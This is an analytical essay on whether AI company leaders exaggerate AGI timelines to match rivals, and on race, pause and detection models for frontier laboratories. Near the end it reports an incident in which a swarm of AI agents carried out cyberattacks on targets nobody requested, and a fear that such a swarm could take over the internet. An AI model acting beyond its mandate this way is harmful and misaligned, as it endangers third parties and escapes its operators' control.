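A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Two companies each have an honest estimate of when AGI will arrive, and each decides how many years, b, to shave off that estimate in public. A company gains directly from sounding early, perhaps because it can raise money more easily, and a measures this gain. The pressure to match the rival is k. The cost of exaggerating, c, covers embarrassment, lawsuits and lost trust. The company's best choice is

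b = (a + k × rival's b) / c

If the companies are alike, they end up with the same b. Then c × b = a + k × b, so b = a/(c − k). With a = 1 and c = 2, the results are:

| Pressure to match (k) | Years each company shaves off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 |

Without any pressure to match, each company exaggerates by half a year. When k is 1, a company that sees its rival exaggerate by half a year raises its own exaggeration to 0.75 years, the rival responds with 0.875, and both continue toward one year. If k were as large as c, the exaggerations would grow without limit.

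Suppose k is 1 and one of the companies starts a funding round, which doubles its a to 2. It now takes about 1.67 years off its claimed timeline instead of one. Its rival takes off about 1.33 years instead of one, and that extra third of a year is escalation, because nothing about the rival's own situation has changed.

Suppose instead that a research result cuts both companies' honest estimates from ten years to six. Their public estimates fall from nine years to five, and each still exaggerates by one year. An outsider sees both companies cut their estimates by four years in the same week and can't tell whether they are copying each other. The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993.

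Exaggeration can also grow because it carries a smaller penalty. If c falls from 2 to 1.5 while k stays at 1, each company shortens its stated timeline by two years instead of one. A vaguer definition of AGI could lower c by making false claims harder to expose.

And k can be negative if a company wins over cautious customers or officials by sounding more careful than its rival. If k is −1 and the rival exaggerates by two years, the company's best reply is to add half a year to its own honest estimate.

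### What the leaders said

The table covers Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. It also includes Brockman's arrival claim.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate | What the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Conceivable within ten years | AI that exceeds experts in most fields |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | A few years, maybe a decade | AI with human-level cognitive abilities |
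| July 2023 | Musk | Five or six years | Superintelligence, AI smarter than humans |
| August 2023 | Amodei | Two or three years | AI that seems like a well-educated person in conversation |
| October 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| January 2024 | Zuckerberg | No date | "General intelligence", without a precise definition |
| April 2024 | Musk | Around the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any one human |
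| September 2024 | Altman | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer | Superintelligence |
| Autumn 2024 | Hassabis | As soon as ten years | AGI |
| October 2024 | Amodei | As early as 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| January 2025 | Altman | No date, but "confident" of the method | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Probably three to five years | AGI |
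| January 2025 | Amodei | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | AI with all of people's complicated abilities |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | "Now in sight" | AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way |
| September 2025 | Altman | By 2030 | Models that do things people cannot |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | "Minimal AGI", able to do what people typically can |
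| December 2025 | Altman | May already have passed | AGI, loosely defined |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | 50% by the end of the decade | AI with all human cognitive abilities |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Perhaps one to two years | AI more capable than everyone |
| July 2026 | Altman | Very close | AGI |
| August 2026 | Musk | End of 2027 | AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level |
| September 2026 | Brockman | Already here | AGI, with users free to disagree |
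| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| November 2026 | Legg | Provisionally 65% before 2028 | Minimal AGI |

The Free Press Journal reported the October estimate from Hassabis, and Digg reported Legg's in November.

The definitions differ too much to rank the leaders by optimism, and they also change over time. In the summer of 2023, Amodei gave a date of about 2026 for AI that could pass for an educated person. In January 2026, he gave a date of about 2027 for AI more capable than everyone. The later date alone suggests he became less optimistic, but he may have become more so, because he was predicting more capable AI.

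### January 2025

Hassabis cut his estimate roughly in half over the winter of 2024–25, just as Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In January 2025, Amodei said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities would arrive in the next two or three years. Hassabis was the last of the three to become so optimistic, which fits the idea that he was matching the others.

But all three had also just seen reasoning models work. In December, OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 25%, and Google had released a reasoning model of its own. These advances were a good reason for a leader to shorten an estimate, regardless of what competitors were saying.

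In March 2025, Hassabis again gave an estimate of five to ten years. Altman and Amodei had not withdrawn their claims, so if he had shortened his estimate in January to match theirs, he had the same reason to keep it short in March. He may just have worded his estimate differently in different interviews. Either way, pressure from rivals explains his behaviour rather poorly.

Altman's call to lower expectations is even harder to explain as escalation. On 20 January 2025, he wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told followers to cut their expectations "100x". "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he added (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Three days earlier, Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, had also complained of "vague AI hype" and written that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

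Much of the excitement had come from OpenAI employees' teasers, and the writer Gwern Branwen had suggested that OpenAI's models might already be able to help build better ones without limit. Altman was correcting what people had read into the teasers, but he did not retract his own claim from two weeks earlier.

Such a correction makes sense even for a company that likes to exaggerate. Followers who expect AGI next month will soon be disappointed, and they will still remember who raised their hopes. A company that promises AGI within a few years has much longer before anyone can complain. One would therefore expect leaders to be boldest about dates a few years away. Altman's two statements that January fit this pattern quite well.

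### Longer estimates in 2025

Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, reported that by August 2025 Altman thought the term AGI was not useful, though earlier that year he had been eager to say AGI was imminent. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and it disappointed many people who had expected a bigger leap.

Forecasters outside the companies were also becoming more cautious. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts repeated forecasts by 15 people and groups of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It uses roughly this definition for all of them. Amodei and Hassabis are the only heads of frontier laboratories on the chart.

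Most forecasters on the chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Amodei and the forecasting site Metaculus, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

Most of these forecasters have no laboratory to finance or rival to match, so in the model their a and k would be close to zero. Their forecasts still moved in the same directions as the leaders' did. News about AI is therefore enough to explain the direction of the leaders' changes, though the leaders could have moved further than the news justified.

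The comparison has weaknesses. Outside forecasters also hear the leaders' claims, and if they believe them, escalation between laboratories would shorten their forecasts too. Some also have inside knowledge of the laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters, used to work at OpenAI. FutureSearch admits that its definition fits some of the forecasts poorly, and it rounds their dates to four points in time, so the chart can't show whose forecasts changed first.

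In July 2025, when most outsiders were becoming more cautious, Zuckerberg wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". News available to all the companies explains this poorly, especially since Meta's own Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring. But Meta was offering researchers very high pay to join its new superintelligence laboratory, and few would have joined to pursue a distant goal. Zuckerberg therefore stood to gain directly from a bold claim, whether or not competitors were making similar ones.

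Zuckerberg's choice of word may be better evidence that he was matching his rivals' claims. In January 2024 he talked about general intelligence. A year later Altman named superintelligence as OpenAI's next aim, and Sutskever had already put the word in his company's name. By that summer Zuckerberg was using it too. A leader who talks about superintelligence can sound more ambitious than a rival who talks about AGI, without naming an earlier date. However, "AGI" was also overused by then, so he had other reasons to drop it.

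When Altman gave his 2030 date in September 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) added in its headline that rival AI billionaires expected this even sooner. Journalists routinely make such comparisons, which is one way pressure to match rivals' dates could arise. Altman had probably heard those earlier dates long before, but he still gave a later one.

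### Shorter estimates in early 2026

Amodei and Hassabis discussed AGI on the same stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%, while Amodei stood by a much earlier date. A week later, Axios reported on a new essay in which Amodei wrote that AI might be "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years". He said this was not certain and depended on progress continuing at the same exponential rate.

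Hassabis kept to his later date for AGI even when sitting next to Amodei, which suggests that competitors' claims do not put strong pressure on him. Google pays for his laboratory out of its profits, so he has less need than Amodei to excite outside investors.

Hassabis later shortened his estimate, in October 2026, to two to three years. But by then Amodei's date had been public for nine months, and AI models had improved a great deal. FutureSearch links the outsiders' shift in early 2026 to Anthropic's rapid progress. A rival's products can evidently make forecasters more optimistic, and that effect is easy to mistake for the influence of the rival's claims.

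### OpenAI's arrival claims

OpenAI's leaders moved in steps toward claiming that AGI had arrived. In December 2025, Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central reported. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, but then conceded that it would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July, 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman considered AGI very close and thought GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, though he added that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models.

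In August Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* makes clear that he meant how quickly AI would disrupt business. He had expected this disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies. As in his December 2024 prediction, he seems to have been predicting that AGI would arrive sooner but change less when it arrived.

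OpenAI then launched Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there," according to a Washington Post report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Other quotations from the same briefing sound more hesitant. Axios quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model," and Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Forlini reported that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

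OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, as Android Authority pointed out. But Brockman meant his remark. Less than two weeks after the launch, 新浪网's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reported that he had told the venture capital firm a16z in an interview that humanity had entered the AGI era.

Reporters disagreed on what standard Astra had to meet. Constantin gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined it as a system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as people, although the company's charter requires only "most" such work. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

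Brockman can't have been matching an arrival claim by Amodei, Hassabis or Musk, because their latest estimates all put AGI in the future. He had a new and much stronger AI system to talk about. OpenAI also had less to lose from the claim, because AGI no longer had any consequences under its contract with Microsoft. In the model, this lowers c, which leads to bolder claims even if rivals say nothing.

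Google DeepMind did not respond by claiming AGI too. In October, Hassabis still thought AGI was two to three years away. In November, Legg raised his estimate to a 65% chance that even minimal AGI would arrive before 2028, so he evidently thought it had not arrived yet. Huang repeated OpenAI's claim, but he supplies OpenAI with chips and doesn't compete with it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and couldn't safely have made such a claim, whatever it believed.

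Competitors have a good reason not to match an arrival claim. If Hassabis had agreed that Astra was AGI, he would have conceded that OpenAI got there first. But every company can say that it will reach AGI by 2028, so I expect escalation to be stronger in date claims than in arrival claims.

### Deadlines that slide

Some leaders' predicted dates stay about the same distance away as the years pass. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) compared the two predictions in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and argued that Musk had simply pushed back the date.

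Musk's deadline was about 20 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so it had moved by two years in a little over two years. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet each time and received no reply. A million dollars means little to Musk, so accepting would hardly have proved he was confident, but a public loss would have embarrassed him.

Someone who always promises a major advance by the end of next year would do so even without competitors. Musk appears to do this, and because his competitors are often making bold claims at the same time, his changing deadline can look like escalation.

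An honest forecast can keep slipping. Suppose someone believes that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, however many years have passed without it. Their median forecast is about three years away, and if AGI hasn't arrived three years later, the forecast will still be about three years away. This excuse works less well for Musk, who based his 2024 forecast on the rapid growth of computing power and better software, because two more years of such growth should have brought AGI closer.

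Musk's biggest change was to an earlier date. In July 2023, when he launched xAI, he expected superintelligence in five or six years. Nine months later, he expected AI smarter than any person in less than two years. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the following month. Raising money gives a leader a direct reason to predict an early arrival, so Musk could have been exaggerating without responding to anyone else.

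Legg's date didn't change. He wrote about 2028 on his blog more than a decade before the current race, and in October 2023 and December 2025 he was still giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He kept that estimate despite the release of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's models and the claims of his competitors. He raised it to 65% in November 2026, after a year of unusually fast progress. Legg was already optimistic, so he may have felt less pressure than someone with a later date. Even so, a leader at a large laboratory can keep the same forecast for years despite competitors' claims.

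### Were the leaders too optimistic?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected too little. If laboratories had been pushing one another into ever bolder claims, their forecasts should have been far too optimistic.

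Superforecasters (professional-level forecasters) and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that if the leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Todd's examples show how large the errors in the other direction were. He was more optimistic than most when he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September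 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

Todd's finding makes large exaggeration unlikely, at least for claims about the next year or so, but it doesn't rule out escalation. Leaders' honest estimates may have been too late, like everyone else's, and exaggeration could then have brought their public claims closer to the truth. Leaders also see unreleased models, so they can honestly make bolder claims than outsiders.

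It is also unclear how the rule applies to longer forecasts. In January 2026, Amodei gave "1–2 years" for AI more capable than everyone. If leaders are typically up to a year late, that means by about early 2029. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, it could mean early 2032. Todd's 18 months of data can't show which is right.

AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades what it considers the loudest predictions about AI, gives a less flattering record. By 4 September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only one had come true. The four misses included Musk's prediction for the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then.

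The website's results conflict with Todd's less than they seem to. It counts a forecast as a miss if it hasn't come true by its deadline, while Todd looked at how late things were. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's own products, so Amodei's forecast was wrong for the world but came true at his own company after a fairly short delay. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, so it seems harsh to call that a miss. The website also picks prominent predictions, which are probably bolder and therefore more likely to fail.

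People without a company to promote can also be too early. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario was too cautious in some ways. According to Todd, it projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. A date that turns out to be a year or two early is therefore weak evidence that its author was exaggerating.

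### Sounding more sober than a rival

Leaders sometimes compete by sounding less excited than one another. In an August 2026 interview, Altman called the industry too ambitious and mocked people who offer the public cures and cheap goods in return for control over the public's future. He called this "a terrible sales pitch". He did not name anyone, but Business Insider and SiliconANGLE thought he meant Amodei.

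Amodei had also been trying to sound sober. The week before, he had written that most people find it deceptive when AI companies say AI will cure cancer. He also wrote that the most accurate criticism of the companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their promises. The Next Web credits The New World with finding a 2025 blog post in which Altman himself wrote that AI might cure cancer with enough computing power.

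In this exchange, each man gained by distancing himself from big promises, which is what a negative k would look like. But neither gave a later date for AGI, and a sober tone doesn't guarantee a cautious forecast. Amodei combines warnings about AI with one of the earliest dates of any leader. The early date makes the warnings more urgent and would also support a case for slowing down.

Hassabis is a better example, because his dates were usually later than his rivals'. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose that portrays Hassabis as a scientist forced into a race he didn't want, and Altman as a gifted salesman. A scientist with a Nobel Prize may lose more by being wrong than a start-up founder, and has less need to sound impressive. According to Roose, Hassabis also doubted that simply making models larger would work as well as it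 did. So his later dates may have been good strategy, or just what he believed.

### What data would identify escalation?

The most direct evidence would be private forecasts made in the same weeks as the public ones. If a laboratory told its board that AGI was six years away while its chief executive publicly said four, the gap between its private and public forecasts would be two years. Researchers could check whether that gap grew after a rival made a bold claim. Court cases have already made some internal messages public, and plans for buying computing power might also show what a laboratory expects.

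Without private forecasts, researchers could use independent forecasters as a comparison group. Suppose that in the month after one company's bold claim, rival leaders bring their dates forward by 1.5 years on average, and independent forecasters by half a year. The extra year could be escalation. But if this difference typically varies by two years from case to case for unrelated reasons, it would take about 16 cases to reduce the typical error in the average to half a year. The six leaders have made few claims with both a date and a stable definition, so there are not yet enough cases.

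To test whether one company's claims push the others to claim more, researchers would need definitions that stay fixed. Ideally, they would ask the same people the same question every few months. The website AI Digest asked forecasters a common set of questions about AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI helped analyse the results. A similar survey of laboratory leaders would be more useful than a collection of podcast quotes, if the leaders agreed to take part.

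Researchers could also look for times when a company spoke or fell silent for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Anthropic had to be careful about forecasts between its draft filing in June 2026 and its listing in November. If OpenAI's leaders made bold claims to keep up with Anthropic's, they should have toned them down in those months. Instead they made their boldest claim, but they also released Astra then, so this case alone can't separate the effect of Anthropic's caution from the effect of the release.

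An experiment could more cleanly separate exaggeration from a real change in belief. Researchers could show a rival's recent claim to a randomly chosen half of several hundred laboratory employees, then ask all of them when they expect AGI and what date they would give in a public interview. If the employees who saw the claim gave earlier public dates than the others but similar private ones, the claim would have caused exaggeration. If their private dates were earlier by the same amount, they would have treated the claim as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

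## Do rivals answer a claim by speeding up, giving up or slowing down?

A timeline claim can affect a rival's research even if it doesn't change what the rival says. A laboratory that believes a competitor is close to AGI might spend more to catch up, decide that it has lost and move its money elsewhere, or offer to slow down if the competitor does too. Economists have modelled the first two responses since the 1980s, when they studied patent races. Two models of the third appeared in the summer and autumn of 2026.

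### The discouragement effect

In a patent race, several firms pay for research but only the first to succeed wins the prize. Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues showed in 1983 that a follower may drop out when it is only slightly behind. If the leader can see the follower speeding up, it can speed up too, so the follower would spend more on research and still lose. The follower stays in the race only if it has a chance to leapfrog the leader, for example through a breakthrough that the leader can't foresee.

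Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in 1985. Two years later they added luck, so effort made a firm's progress more likely but not certain. In that model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. Economists call the follower's loss of effort the discouragement effect.

A simpler contest with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Two laboratories compete for a prize of $10 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined progress. The follower has to spend more than the leader to make the same progress. If each laboratory chooses the best response to the other's spending, both end up spending the same amount:

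spending by each = prize × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the follower's chance of winning.

| What the follower pays for the same progress | Follower's chance of winning | Spending by each laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the leader | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| Three times as much | 25% | $1.9 billion |
| Nine times as much | 10% | $0.9 billion |

The leader also spends less when the gap is wide, because a discouraged rival is easy to beat.

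This gives a laboratory a strong reason to bluff. Suppose the two laboratories are really level, but one convinces its rival that the rival is hopelessly behind. The rival then spends $0.9 billion instead of $2.5 billion. The bluffer's best reply is to spend $2.1 billion, which gives it a 70% chance of winning and raises its expected profit from $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion.

But the same claim can make a rival work harder if the rival thought it was ahead. A laboratory that expected to win 90% of the time would spend only $0.9 billion. If it then learned that its competitor had caught up, it would spend $2.5 billion. OpenAI's claims in September 2026 were closer to this case. With Astra, OpenAI had just gained the best model for the first time in about a year, so Anthropic had more reason to speed up than to give up.

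The frontier laboratories show little sign of discouragement. The start-ups that stopped training large models blamed the cost, not a competitor's claims. The clearest cases of speeding up followed product releases. Altman promised to bring OpenAI's releases forward after DeepSeek released R1, and he changed the company's priorities after Google released Gemini 3.

What rivals know about one another can also affect how careful they are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger of an AI disaster rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied the same question for countries that differ in capability and choose how much to invest in safety under incomplete information. A believable claim to be ahead could therefore increase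 or reduce safety. A company that learns it is level with a rival has a reason to cut corners, while one that learns it is far ahead can take its time.

### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. If people believe they are racing, they have a reason to neglect safety and less reason to cooperate.

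*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins its account of why people favour racing with statements by Amodei, Altman and Hassabis that AGI is close. It then lists four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who owns it, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. Claims that AGI is close support the first assumption, and a company's warnings about a fast-moving rival support the last.

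People who favour racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing no matter what the other does, so neither has any reason to care what the other says about its plans.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk reduces the value of racing alone to 2.5 and of racing together to 1. Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does, since holding back together is worth 3, but still prefers to race if the other races. It will hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. A politician or chief executive who convinces one side that the other is already racing can then start a race that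 neither side wanted, even if the claim is false.

Which of these games the laboratories are playing depends mostly on how dangerous they think AGI is. The prisoner's dilemma better describes the situation of a leader who sees little danger, and race rhetoric doesn't change what that leader does. Race rhetoric matters most among people who take the danger seriously but don't trust their rivals.

### Safe and Unsafe moves in an experiment

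Most of this work is theoretical, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple online race game for money. Each player acted as a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

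The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the winner's share of Unsafe moves, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

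Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, and the strongest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

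The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the patterns.

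Players also saw their opponent's true position and last move on the screen, so they never had to decide whether to believe a claim, as a laboratory does when a rival announces that AGI is near. They couldn't leave the race either, so the experiment can't show whether people who fall behind give up. A version in which players see only their opponents' own reports of progress, and can quit, would be much closer to the problem of timeline claims.

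If the copying is real, what a laboratory does should influence its rivals more than what it says. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of the game in which strategies that earn more become more common. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. At 60%, starting with Unsafe and then copying did better. The higher risk therefore favored a cautious first move in the model, but real players in the 90% version still often chose Unsafe.

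### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a value-aligned rival project that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details settled case by case.

This makes a rival's timeline a possible trigger. Amodei in 2025 and Legg in 2026 forecast that such AI was probably less than three years away, but OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

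OpenAI could do so without breaking its promise. Amodei and Legg were forecasting when somebody would build such AI, not how likely their own companies were to build it. OpenAI can also decide for itself whether a competitor is value-aligned. And if Brockman was right that OpenAI had already reached AGI in September 2026, no rival could reach it first, so the promise no longer applied.

The promise also gives other laboratories a reason to exaggerate. A laboratory that convinced OpenAI it had a better-than-even chance of success would lose its strongest competitor and gain OpenAI's help. OpenAI would therefore have to inspect the laboratory's unreleased models before it stopped competing, and few companies would show those to a rival that might decide to continue.

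### When each company would stop if the other did

Two laboratories may also both prefer to stop, without either yielding to the other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of the problem.

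Two firms develop a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. While either firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

A firm keeps going as long as its progress raises its profits at a faster rate than disaster strikes. Beyond that point, it would rather stop if its rival does. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it, be the only one taking the risk, and stop too.

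The problem is harder when it takes time to notice that a rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing raises a firm's profits by 50% a year, a racing rival lowers them by 25%, and disaster would strike after one year of racing on average. The discount rate is 10%. A firm that now earns $1 billion a year would face these values:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
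| Both firms stop now | $10 billion |
| Both race until disaster strikes | $1.18 billion |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | $0.74 billion |

In this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, but stopping alone and unnoticed is worse than racing. A firm gains by stopping first only if its rival will notice within 15 years on average. Disaster would probably come much sooner, so a rival that takes 15 years on average has only a one-in-16 chance of noticing in time. Even that small chance is enough, because the reward for stopping together is so large. If detection is slower, both firms may race until disaster strikes.

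Trust matters as well as detection. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm might face a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. In the same example, suppose a rival takes two years on average to notice a stop. If each firm puts the chance that the other would ever stop below about 9%, both race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they might both stop at once or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17%, a firm has reason to stop first if it thinks its rival won't. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

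These percentages are low because racing is close to suicidal in the example. With a less dangerous technology, firms would need more trust.

Faster detection can keep both firms racing. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped has less to lose by racing on until it is sure. At a trust level of about 8%, both firms can agree to stop at once if detection takes three years, but if it takes one year, each prefers to wait for the other, so neither stops. Going first is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about seven months.

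A public call to slow down does little to build this kind of trust, because a company that never intends to stop could make the same call. If its rivals believed it would stop, they might stop and leave it in front.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Laboratories can restart after a pause, unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets firms change speed whenever they like. In its model, safety research advances steadily in the background, at less than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid it entirely by advancing at the same speed.

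Two rivals both race when the danger is low, and each slows down when it is high, even if the other might be cheating. When the danger is in between, they can keep to the safe pace only because each expects that its own cheating would lead the other to start racing.

That threat works badly if a laboratory can hide its progress. A company that tests a new model internally for six months before releasing it can use that time to build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing.

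To put numbers on this, suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 60% and lowers its rival's by 30%. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the discount rate is 50%. These figures are invented, but Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives the longest time that progress can stay hidden without ruining cooperation:

| Yearly rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest hidden period that still allows a safe pace |
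|---|---|
| Below 15% | None, since both firms race anyway |
| 17% | About 5 months |
| 20% | About 13 months |
| 25% | Almost 3 years |
| 30% or more | Any |

Quick detection makes a safe pace possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, if each firm expects the other to race, both will, however long or short the delay in detection.

The model also leaves out harm to anyone except the firms. A disaster that killed many people but left profits intact would give profit-seeking firms no reason to slow down. Leaders who care about the public would slow down more readily than the model predicts.

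Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the laboratories could shorten the hidden period, because a rival would learn about a fast new model before its release. Amodei had proposed the same thing twelve days before their paper.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Pressure to slow down had been building by September 2026. In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gained 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, and wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic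 boss urges AI slowdown*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

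He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

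Altman and Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Hassabis soon did too. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories but noted that others were still pushing for acceleration. President Trump, whose government would have had to help with the second step, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

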